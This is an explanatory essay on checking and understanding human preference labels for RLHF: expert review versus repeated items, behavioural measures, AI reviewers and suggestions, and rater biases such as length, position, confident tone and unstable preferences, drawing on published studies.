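$$p\,p_e + (1-p)(1-p_e) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

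Averaging over guesses and careful judgments gives an expected agreement of

$$\frac{1 + c\theta}{2}$$

where $c$ is the average of $4(p-\tfrac{1}{2})(p_e-\tfrac{1}{2})$ over all comparisons. It measures how clear and how widely shared the preferences are. It is 1 if everyone, including the expert, would always choose the same answer, and 0 if every comparison is a toss-up. It is negative if the expert's taste runs against the raters'.

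With $c = 0.4$, a fully careful rater matches the expert 70 per cent of the time, slightly less often than OpenAI's researchers matched each other in 2020. In Anthropic's 2022 project, researchers and raters agreed about 63 per cent of the time, so $c\theta$ is about 0.26.

The instructions given to the expert also affect $c$. Suppose 80 per cent of careful people prefer answer A. If the expert gives a personal preference, and is as likely as other careful people to prefer A, the comparison adds 0.36 to the average. If the expert names the answer most careful people would choose, and gets it right, the comparison adds 0.6.

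Liu and colleagues estimated how many items per rater an expert would have to check in four existing sets of preference labels. In three of them (PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra), the expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 items to reduce the combined risk of passing a careless rater and failing a fully careful one to a reasonable level. Most comparisons in these sets are close, so careful labels look much like guesses. The fourth set, Skywork, required far fewer checks because most of its comparisons have a clear winner, so a guess is visibly wrong about half the time on those comparisons.

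Even these figures are optimistic, because they are lower bounds for the best possible test, in which the checker knows what share of people prefer each answer and can rely mainly on the clear comparisons. A real expert has only their own opinion of which answer is better. A weekly check on a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week would still mean reviewing a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with the budget for this could have the experts do the labelling, and would then need someone to check the experts.

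A simple count of matches needs more items than the best possible test. With $c = 0.4$, a rater with a commitment rate of 0.95 should match the expert 69 per cent of the time, and a rater with a rate of 0.80 should match 66 per cent of the time. Suppose a manager wants a test that 80 per cent of the better raters pass but only 5 per cent of the worse ones. The standard formula for the number of items is

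$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

With $p_0 = 0.66$ and $p_1 = 0.69$, it gives about 1,500 items.

More checking doesn't solve the problem of taste, because $c$ differs from rater to rater. Someone with a commitment rate of 0.95 and a $c$ of 0.34 will match the expert about 66 per cent of the time, the same rate as the less careful rater in the example. The expert could instead judge whether each label is defensible under the guidelines. This would avoid penalising careful raters with unusual tastes, but it would also pass most guesses on close comparisons.

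### Repeated items

Repeated items replace the expert with the rater's own earlier label. A rater who guessed on an item will match that label half the time. A careful rater usually matches it, but may honestly judge the same pair differently on another day. The model represents this with a number $\delta$: careful raters reverse a share $\delta/2$ of their labels. Expected agreement is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\theta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

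If $\delta$ is 0.1, careful raters reverse one label in 20. A rater with a commitment rate of 0.95 should agree with their earlier labels 92.8 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 0.80 should do so 86 per cent of the time. Telling the two apart takes about 140 repeats, roughly a tenth of the number of expert checks needed.

The table applies the same formula to other cases. The row for gold assumes that every careful person would choose the settled answer.

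| Check | Agreement at 0.80 commitment | Agreement at 0.95 commitment | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, $c = 0.26$ | 60.4% | 62.4% | About 3,900 |
| Expert review, $c = 0.4$ | 66% | 69% | About 1,500 |
| Expert review, $c = 0.6$ | 74% | 78.5% | About 560 |
| Repeated items, $\delta = 0.1$ | 86% | 92.8% | About 140 |
| Undisputed gold, $c = 1$ | 90% | 97.5% | About 70 |

The formula for repeats doesn't include other people's preferences, so it doesn't penalise a rater with minority tastes. Repeats also add little work. A rater who produces 1,000 labels a week could complete 140 repeats in about three weeks if they made up 5 per cent of the work.

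The test in the example would still fail one in five of the better raters, which is a lot if failing has consequences. A manager could instead set it to fail only 5 per cent of the better raters and catch 80 per cent of the worse ones. That would take about 110 repeats or, as before, about 1,500 expert checks.

### How consistent careful raters are

In this model, repeats are more informative than expert review whenever $1-\delta$ exceeds $c$. Liu and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, because a careful person's preferences should be fairly stable. They assume a $\delta$ of only 0.02 in their main calculations of what better monitoring is worth to a company.

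The limited evidence from preference labels is less encouraging. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that participants who judged the same items again after three days repeated their first choice 68 per cent of the time. If they judged 90 per cent of items with care, $\delta$ was 0.6, so repeats would be no more informative than expert review with $c = 0.4$, and the example would again need about 1,500 items. This estimate is rough, partly because participants could also answer "about the same", which gave them another way to depart from their first choice.

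A single value of $\delta$ also probably does not fit every item. In that study, 34 of 46 strong preferences were unchanged after three days, but only 17 of 29 slight ones were. The difference could be due to chance, but we would expect it if people are less consistent on close comparisons. If so, self-agreement will fall as the policy improves and its answers become harder to tell apart, even if raters are just as careful.

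People seem steadier at some other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale, and each saw three pairs again with the two answers swapped. They gave the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases and for similarity of meaning in 19 of 24, and were never more than one point off. Yet different people agreed less about meaning than about anything else they rated, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33. Raters can therefore disagree with each other even when each is fairly consistent, and repeats are most useful in this situation.

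Honest inconsistency can also follow a pattern. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments, labelled each segment's function, and repeated the task months later. The expert placed the boundaries in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The two sequences of labels were much the same, but offset by one step. Under the model, this would count as random reversal, although the expert had evidently read the texts carefully.

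A self-agreement rate shows only the product $\theta(1-\delta)$. A rater who agrees with their earlier labels 90 per cent of the time might judge every item with care and have a $\delta$ of 0.2, or judge 80 per cent of items with care and have a $\delta$ of 0. It therefore makes sense to give some trusted raters the same repeats and use their scores as the standard.

The formula also assumes that a rater who judged an item carefully the first time will do so again. If attention instead varies independently between the two judgments, the comparison is informative only when both are careful, and $\theta$ in the formula becomes $\theta^2$. With $\delta = 0.1$, a self-agreement rate of 86 per cent would then imply a commitment rate of 0.89 instead of 0.80. A fixed cut-off on the estimated commitment rate therefore depends on an assumption that nobody has tested on preference labels. Ranking raters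 by self-agreement doesn't require that assumption, as long as they see similar items.

### What repeats miss

A rater who always picks the longer answer will pass every repeated-item check, and the model will estimate a commitment rate close to 1. The same will happen with a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when that isn't the intended meaning, an example from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Detecting either problem requires asking raters how they understood the criterion, or comparing groups of raters to see whether they judge the same items differently.

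Swapping the two answers when an item is repeated exposes raters who always choose the same side. A rater who always clicks on the left has perfect self-agreement if the order stays the same, but contradicts every earlier choice if the order is swapped. Guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement, so a score well below that suggests a preference for one side. Swapping does not catch raters who choose by length.

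Memory is harder to deal with. If a rater judges only 40 per cent of items with care and $\delta = 0.1$, self-agreement should be 68 per cent. If the rater also recognises half of the repeats and copies the earlier choices, self-agreement rises to 84 per cent, nearly the same as for a rater who judges 80 per cent of items with care and remembers none of the repeats. Memory also narrows the gap between good raters and mediocre ones. If everyone recognised half of the repeats, the example above would need about 290 repeats instead of 140.

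Longer gaps between the two showings should help. The similarity study left at least 12 items between them, probably around nine minutes, since two rounds of about 40 items took an hour in total. Raters can easily remember a distinctive answer for that long. The three-day gap in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is safer, but after several months a reversal may reflect a lasting change in the rater's criteria, which is a matter for drift monitoring.

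Paraphrasing makes an item harder to recognise, but it can change the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* compared harm ratings that the same person gave to prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7 per cent of cases, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a more technically worded version. The researchers treat this as sensitivity to surface wording, though the second version may have been harder to understand. Rewriting an answer in a preference comparison can make it better or worse, so it is safer to reword only the prompt.

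Projects can also look for contradictions without repeating items. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should normally prefer A to C. This is a weak test, because a rater choosing at random would contradict themselves on only a quarter of the sets of three answers they compared in pairs, and one choosing by length never would. Raters who rank several answers at once, as InstructGPT's did, can't produce such a contradiction.

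Repeating items can affect how raters work. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that repeats take time and money, and cites Klaus Krippendorff's warning that retesting can make people careless, distracted or less strict as they tire. A few repeats spread over a long period should cause less of this than a long retest at the end.

Consistency may also be related to opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Some of this difference may arise because anyone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A project that kept only its most consistent raters would still have ended up with a stricter group.

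*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes a tool that combines a rater's self-agreement and average agreement with others in one weighted score. This makes raters easy to rank but hides differences that a manager needs to see. A rater who is very consistent but often disagrees with colleagues may have unusual tastes, have misunderstood the task or be following a simple rule, while one who scores badly on both measures may be guessing. It is better to keep the two figures separate and read some of the rater's labels.

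### Behavioural measures

Labelling tools record much else about how people work, at almost no extra cost. The most obvious measure is time per item. At 250 words a minute, reading two 200-word answers takes more than a minute and a half, so the three-second minimum in Potato's sample settings catches only people who hardly looked at them. A higher minimum would catch more skimming, but it would also flag raters who had good reason to decide quickly, for example because one answer was in the wrong language. Raters can get around any minimum by waiting before they click.

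Long times are even harder to interpret, because the rater may have been thinking or taking a break. Markiewicz and colleagues measured the time between consecutive submissions and ignored anything under one minute or over 20 minutes. They warned that this measure was better for following a trend than for timing individual items. A sudden fall in a rater's usual time on texts of similar length is therefore more informative than one fast label.

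If the tool randomises the order of answers, a careful rater should choose the left-hand one about half the time. A rater who guesses on a fifth of items, and always clicks left when guessing, will choose it about 60 per cent of the time. With the error rates used earlier, about 150 ordinary labels are enough to detect this, without repeated items or expert review. This check will miss raters who guess by alternating sides or at random, because they also choose the left-hand answer about half the time.

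The same idea applies to length, but there is no reason to expect raters to pick the longer answer 50 per cent of the time, because longer answers may be better. It is more useful to compare each rater with others on the same items. Someone who picks the longer answer 95 per cent of the time when colleagues pick it 60 per cent of the time may be using length as a shortcut, and suitable gold-standard items can confirm this.

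Ties need the same kind of comparison. A rater who often chooses "about the same" may be avoiding work, or may have been given a batch of nearly identical answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 18 per cent of the judgments that passed quality checks were ties. Under the standard instructions, the share was 21.1 per cent when GPT-5.2 wrote both answers and 9.8 per cent when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Two equally careful raters could therefore have very different tie rates because they saw answers from different models.

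Showing the same text on both sides is a clearer test of whether a rater uses ties sensibly. The similarity study included such pairs, and raters gave them the maximum score in 46 of 48 judgments. In a preference task, a rater who calls one of two identical answers "much better" isn't reading them. Identical answers are obvious at a glance, though, so the test is easy to pass.

Repeated items can also test the strength scale. If a rater's "much better" labels are no more stable than their "slightly better" ones, their strength ratings probably carry little information. The distribution of labels alone doesn't show whether a rater who uses only the ends of the scale is careless, decisive or following the vendor's training.

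Written reasons give the most detail. A reason such as "shorter, so better" reveals a misunderstanding that click counts could not identify. But a good reason is weak evidence that the rater chose carefully. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI answers and then explain their choices on a separate page. For four of each person's comparisons, the page secretly presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91 per cent of these swaps and wrote reasons that matched genuine ones in length and timing.

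One person had picked an answer explaining that Lucifer's title "morning star" refers to the planet Venus. After the swap, this person praised the other answer as specific and accurate, though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, which must have made the swaps harder to notice, and some people still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Even so, an auditor who read only the reasons would have found many of them convincing. Reasons should be more useful if people give them while both answers are on screen, or if they are asked what is wrong with the rejected answer.

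Some raters may have a chatbot write their reasons. Potato can record typing and flag text that was pasted in or entered implausibly fast. Its documentation warns against rejecting work automatically, since dictation, mobile keyboards and assistive technology can produce the same signs. All of these measures are better for deciding whose work to read than whose pay to cut. Cutting pay based on them also gives raters a reason to game them.

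### AI models as reviewers

A language model can cheaply relabel every comparison and flag the labels that differ from its own. In the commitment-rate model, this is expert review with unlimited time but possibly a low $c$.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests how low agreement between AI reviewers and raters can be. Participants asked their own questions and compared answers, one of which drew on stored information about them. A language model that had this information picked the answer people had called "much better" only 59.6 per cent of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8 per cent. As a reviewer, the language model would have flagged about 40 per cent of these labels, even though they recorded the participants' strongest preferences. The models also favoured the personalised answer much more often than the participants did, so the flags would have fallen mainly on people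 who disliked personalisation. The task was unusually personal, and AI reviewers probably do better on ordinary prompts.

Factual questions suit AI review better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that checked whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. It was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual raters and 80.6 per cent for a majority vote. But on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the system was least confident, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the majority vote.

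These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a flag is right. If the errors of raters and the system were independent, an individual rater would be right in about 30 per cent of disagreements with the system about whether a sentence is accurate. On the sentences where the system is least confident, the raters' majority vote would be right in about 62 per cent of disagreements. A project should therefore look at the system's confidence before acting on a flag, and treat even a confident flag as a reason to check the label, not to reverse it. A flag is weaker evidence of an error in a preference label, because both sides of the disagreement may be reasonable.

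An AI reviewer is probably best used to choose which labels a human expert reads first. The expert should judge each comparison before seeing the AI's choice, and also read a random sample of labels that the AI did not flag. Otherwise nobody will find the mistakes that the AI and the rater share.

### AI suggestions shown to raters

Some projects show raters an AI's opinion before they choose. This can affect all the checks above, because a rater who accepts every suggestion may agree with colleagues, with the AI reviewer and with their own earlier labels.

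*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the clearest test of how a model's suggestions affect raters' labels. In the study, 410 people marked the themes in excerpts from community conversations. For the main experiment, GPT-4 suggested themes for 200 excerpts about health and vaccination, and five people labelled each excerpt. Without seeing the suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40 per cent of GPT-4's themes. In other groups that saw them, a majority chose between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five people chose rose from 8 to as much as 38 per cent.

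The suggestions saved no time, though people who saw them also had to rate how useful they were. They made people more confident and changed the labels they chose. People applied a theme about basing vaccine decisions on data to 4 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with them. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the correct answers, GPT-4's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1, although its labels had not changed. Potato's documentation recommends tracking how often people modify pre-filled answers as a measure of the model's quality. Given these results, a low rate of changes may mainly reflect how readily people accept suggestions.

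A video-labelling study found a smaller effect and interpreted it more favourably. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) asked 18 volunteers to divide videos into segments and mark any crimes, accidents or disasters. Six people labelled each of 30 videos, three with suggested segments and three without. Suggestions cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds. Agreement between raters was 0.67 with suggestions and 0.62 without, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

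The assisted raters were not necessarily more accurate. Gutiérrez and colleagues compared each person's labels with a consensus of all six raters, and the match was almost the same with suggestions (0.64) as without (0.63). They concluded that suggestions had reduced random variation without distorting anyone's judgment. But three of the six had seen the suggestions. If they had copied them, the consensus would have moved towards the suggestions, and the copied labels would still have matched it well.

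The extra agreement therefore looks more like convergence than accuracy, since greater accuracy should also have improved the match with the consensus. Some convergence may be harmless here, because a shared convention is useful if people differ only over the exact second at which a scene begins. It is more worrying if suggestions change what people count as an accident. Comparing both groups with a consensus of unassisted raters, or with labels settled by experts, would help distinguish these cases.

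The Google DeepMind experiments could measure accuracy separately from convergence because each sentence had a known answer. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, unassisted raters were right 69.3 per cent of the time. Showing them search results and quotations from web pages, without the AI's verdict, raised this to 73.3 per cent. This evidence helped when the AI's verdict was correct and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong, so there was no clear overall gain.

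In a later round, the same pool of raters had improved their unassisted accuracy on the full set from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than working alone. A project that uses assistance should therefore keep testing it, for example by hiding the suggestions on a random share of each rater's items and comparing the labels. If a rater agrees with the AI only when its suggestions are visible, that agreement is not independent evidence that either is right.

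## Why raters give inconsistent or biased answers

Some rater errors are random and partly cancel out when several people judge the same item. Others are biases, where most people err in the same direction, and adding raters doesn't help. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100, and their data contain examples of both. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared the scores for requests that they considered equivalent. In one pair, the user asked how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses. The two versions were scored more than 30 points apart by 22 per cent of people, but the averages were almost the same, at 48 and 49. In another pair, the user asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Here 24 per cent of people gave very different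 scores, and the averages also differed, at 80 and 65. More raters would make each of the reactor averages more precise but wouldn't close the gap between them.

The Bradley–Terry model shows how much harm a bias can do. Suppose 60 per cent of raters would prefer the shorter of two answers if length had no effect on them, which is a reward difference of 0.41. If a bias adds $b$ to the longer answer's reward, the share who choose the shorter one is

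$$\sigma(0.41 - b)$$

With $b = 0.99$, an estimate discussed below, 36 per cent of raters choose it. A majority of five raters would choose it 25 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 raters 7 per cent of the time. Without the bias, these majorities would choose it 68 and 85 per cent of the time.

Enough random errors can also lead to bias. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data after reversing some of the labels at random. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed, which left the labels with no information. A reward model that learns little from its labels may therefore rely more on length.

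### Answer position

Position bias is the easiest bias to deal with. If the tool shows the answers in random order, each answer appears on the side the rater favours about half the time, so the bias adds noise without favouring either answer.

Position bias seems small in people. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found a difference of 5.1 percentage points between preferences for the first and second answers, part of which may have arisen because stronger models wrote more of the second answers. They cite differences of 25 to 75 per cent for AI judges.

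Position probably matters more when raters have little else to base a choice on. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Asking raters whether position influenced them is therefore unlikely to reveal whether it did.

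Repeating pairs with the answers swapped is a better test for position bias, and *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) did this with 15 pairs of answers per instruction. Raters who guess will also contradict themselves, but they should pick left twice about as often as right twice, so comparing those two rates is more informative than counting contradictions.

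### Length and formatting

Showing answers in random order does not correct for raters' bias towards longer ones. In MultiPref, a public set of human preference labels, one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other in 58.7 per cent of judgments. The longer answer won 73 per cent of these, according to *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to correct for such biases during training. It reports the length bias as 0.99, the logarithm of the odds of 73 to 27.

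That estimate counts the whole preference for longer answers as bias, although longer answers may be better. If raters who ignored length would still have chosen the longer answer 65 per cent of the time because it was more complete, the bias would be only $\ln(73/27) - \ln(65/35) \approx 0.38$.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to separate length from quality. In its original comparisons, the answer designed to be better was also the longer one 99.3 per cent of the time. Always choosing the longer answer would have been right almost every time, but the raters picked the better answer only 66.9 per cent of the time, so they evidently weren't choosing by length alone. Twelve of them later judged 300 comparisons in which a new version of the weaker answer was longer than the better one. The researchers concluded that this test still could not isolate length bias, because the added text might contain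 useful analysis.

The preference for length also differs between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones on average, and that polite phrases were about equally common in both. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the MultiPref figure, which covers only pairs with a large difference in length.

Developers can reduce length bias by making answers similar in length. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) told every AI model to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly to limit this bias and partly to avoid tiring raters. But labels collected this way reveal little about how raters judge long answers.

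Formatting, tone and opening words may also influence raters. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, lists all three as possible biases but does not measure them. It argues that many such biases come from ordinary human judgment rather than labelling errors, which makes them hard to remove while collecting labels. This seems right when a rater prefers bullet points because they are easier to read, but that preference becomes a problem when it leads the rater to overlook a mistake.

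### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes raters miss mistakes. They instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or hesitantly, and hid these instructions from the raters. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer sounded. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

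Raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. Raters also thought hesitant answers contained more factual errors than answers in the models' normal tone, but the researchers found fewer in the hesitant answers, which tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. These correlations alone don't show that tone raised the scores, because better answers may sound more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence, since it measures how many errors raters missed. But the researchers were testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

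If raters reward a confident tone, training on their labels should make models sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command when raters judged their answers equally good. The two models differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of RLHF.

The study also found that a poor overall impression affects judgments about specific errors. Raters were shown some off-topic answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. They scored these lower more than 97 per cent of the time, which shows that they were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although the mismatch shouldn't have affected either. Asking separate questions about accuracy and relevance therefore doesn't guarantee that raters judge them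 separately.

### Missing expertise

In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, refusals lowered overall quality scores the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt had much less effect. This is probably because raters can spot a refusal immediately, whereas checking a fact takes knowledge or time. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes a similar point about single overall ratings, citing evidence that people put fluency ahead of accuracy. An overall score doesn't show which quality the rater had in mind.

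Raters who don't know enough about a subject can be biased, because they tend to believe the same plausible mistakes. They can also be randomly inconsistent. In PluriHarms, more than a fifth of people gave very different scores to the two versions of each technical request, compared with 5 per cent for two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that raters may not know enough to assess the harm of technical requests. But the Goldman Sachs questions were also obviously harmless, with an average score of 6, so their scores had less room to differ.

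The effect of expertise alone is hard to measure. The "experts" in Hosking and colleagues' study were the researchers, who may have worked more carefully as well as knowing more. Search results also helped raters in the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiments, at least at first, so part of the problem is that raters lack information.

### Fatigue and the order of questions

Tired raters may start repeating the same label without thinking. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured this repetition in three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh. Two of the three also produced more runs of at least five identical labels from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement between raters was falling fastest.

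Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but a change in the texts could have had the same effect. If labels are independent and label $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of them, the average run length is about

$$\frac{1}{1 - \sum_k p_k^2}$$

If each label is independent of the one before, runs of the same label average 1.5 items when three labels are equally common. The average rises to about 1.8 if one label makes up 60 per cent of the total and the other two make up 20 per cent each. Chance-corrected agreement can also fall when one label becomes much more common than the others, even if raters are just as careful.

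Preference tasks avoid this confusion because random order keeps the left-hand answer correct about half the time. Among 100 such labels, there is about a 9 per cent chance that luck alone will produce a run of ten or more on the same side. One long run is therefore no reason to accuse a rater, but several in the last hour of a shift would suggest fatigue.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that sustained stress from distressing work could shift raters' preferences, so that labels partly reflect the rater's state. If a whole team spent a week reading disturbing material, its members might all shift in the same direction, and averaging their labels would not correct for it. So far this is a hypothesis with a proposed method for testing it.

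The order and layout of questions can also change answers. In an experiment in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), people judged whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. They marked 40.0 per cent of tweets as offensive when both questions were on one screen, but only 33.8 per cent in one version that changed the order of the questions. The share marked as hate speech hardly changed. The paper also cites survey research showing that such effects are larger for opinions than for facts, so preference labels are probably vulnerable to them.

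Giving each rater the items in a different order helps with both problems, because the same comparison won't always come at the end of a shift or right after an especially bad pair of answers.

### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters may have no preference to begin with, whereas the explanations above assume they have one that something distorts. Their argument draws on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Converse concluded that these people had no stable opinion but answered anyway.

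Some people form an opinion only when asked, based on whatever stands out at that moment. For example, they choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it has a "10% mortality rate". They may also choose A over B but give B a higher score. Economists have long debated what choices reveal, and Lambert cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that a choice is not the same as a preference.

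Ghafouri and colleagues propose four types of response, each with its own tests and remedy:

| Type | What happens | How to test for it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers because the task requires it | Repeat the item later | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Ask the question better and interpret the label with caution |
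| Measurement artifact | The label reflects a misread task, a misused scale or careless reading | Swap the order of the answers, and look for ratings that make no sense | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may not be fully formed | Check that it survives time and rewording, and fits the rater's answers on related items | Use the label for training |

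The tests are better for detecting inconsistency than for finding its cause. A rater with no preference may also react to a change of wording, and a rater who forms a new preference each time may also fail a repeated item. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, and to separate the two types they ask whether the content gives people any reason to have a preference. A greeting usually doesn't, while a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity does.

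In the hidden-swap experiment, most participants failed to notice that their choice had been reversed. Wu treats this as further evidence that people construct preferences, but the participants may have had a real preference and forgotten which unfamiliar text they had chosen.

### How often raters contradicted themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PluriHarms and PRISM. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own prompts and scored up to four answers to the first prompt. They used a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. They then continued with the model they had scored highest, and scored two of its answers at each later turn.

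The researchers used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36 per cent) in PluriHarms.

The PluriHarms figure includes many reasonable differences. It covers only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other. About 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction they expected. Using a stricter test, they counted 78 strong inconsistencies, or 11.6 per cent. In 47 of these, a rater scored equivalent requests more than 30 points apart, and in the other 31, a rater scored the milder request more than 15 points higher. One rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat, and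 6 to a more graphic version.

In PRISM, the two answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, and in 44 of those they also came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues read these 44 cases and classified them:

- They called 25 cases (57 per cent) non-attitudes. One person had given the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.
- They called 14 cases (32 per cent) constructed preferences. One person had given 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.
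- Four cases were measurement artifacts. For example, a model had merely repeated the user's prompt, and the same person had scored this 47 and 1.
- One case was a genuine but unsettled preference, about whether an AI should agree with a political statement.

The 57 per cent covers only cases selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that most preference labels reflect no real preference. The 25 non-attitudes make up less than 4 per cent of the 683 near-identical pairs. The true share could be higher, since someone with no preference might still give every greeting the same score.

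The classification also depends on Ghafouri and colleagues' judgment of what people could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 cases about subjective questions, values or specific tasks. This pattern largely follows from their view that nobody has real preferences about greetings, although they see it as support for their categories.

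Raters may also have given many of the contradictory scores on a single screen. Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as ratings from different occasions, but one person gave 100 and 50 to identical replies that mentioned earlier advice about investing. That exchange is unlikely to have occurred word for word in two conversations. More likely, the model produced the same reply twice in one turn and the rater felt obliged to prefer one. Four of the nine published examples from PRISM include a score of exactly 50. If the sliders started in the middle, some raters may have left one untouched.

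Kirk and colleagues checked how consistently people scored identical answers to the same opening prompt. The scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8, so most people were quite consistent. But the identical answers usually appeared together, which makes this a weak test of whether preferences last.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of similar pairs. This figure appears to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs. The pool probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which raters were supposed to score differently.

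A more basic limitation is that both datasets contain scores, while RLHF usually relies on choices between two answers. A person who moves a slider carelessly might still choose the same answer every time. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is closer to the usual task but had only ten participants.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

As mentioned earlier, less consistent raters gave lower harm scores in PluriHarms. The correlation was −0.65, which suggests that inconsistency is a source of bias as well as noise. But Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency does not use repeated items. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm, it is

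$$\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

A rater can have a high ratio, the supposed sign of unstable preferences, just by distinguishing between the harmless and harmful requests that PluriHarms deliberately mixes. Suppose two raters score the same five requests about self-harm, and the random sets have a variance of 900 for both. One gives scores of 95, 90, 100, 95 and 95, for a ratio of 0.01. The other gives 95, 20, 100, 40 and 90, for a ratio of about 1.5, because two of the requests came from people who wanted to keep someone safe. By this measure, the second rater is far less consistent. The second rater also has a lower average score, 69 compared with 95, so careful distinctions could produce the same negative correlation.

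The paper's detailed results suggest that removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11 per cent), fewer than the 18.6 per cent it reports. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict changed on those 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6 per cent seems to add the two together. PluriHarms also contains unusually many borderline requests, on which a small change in the panel can reverse the verdict.

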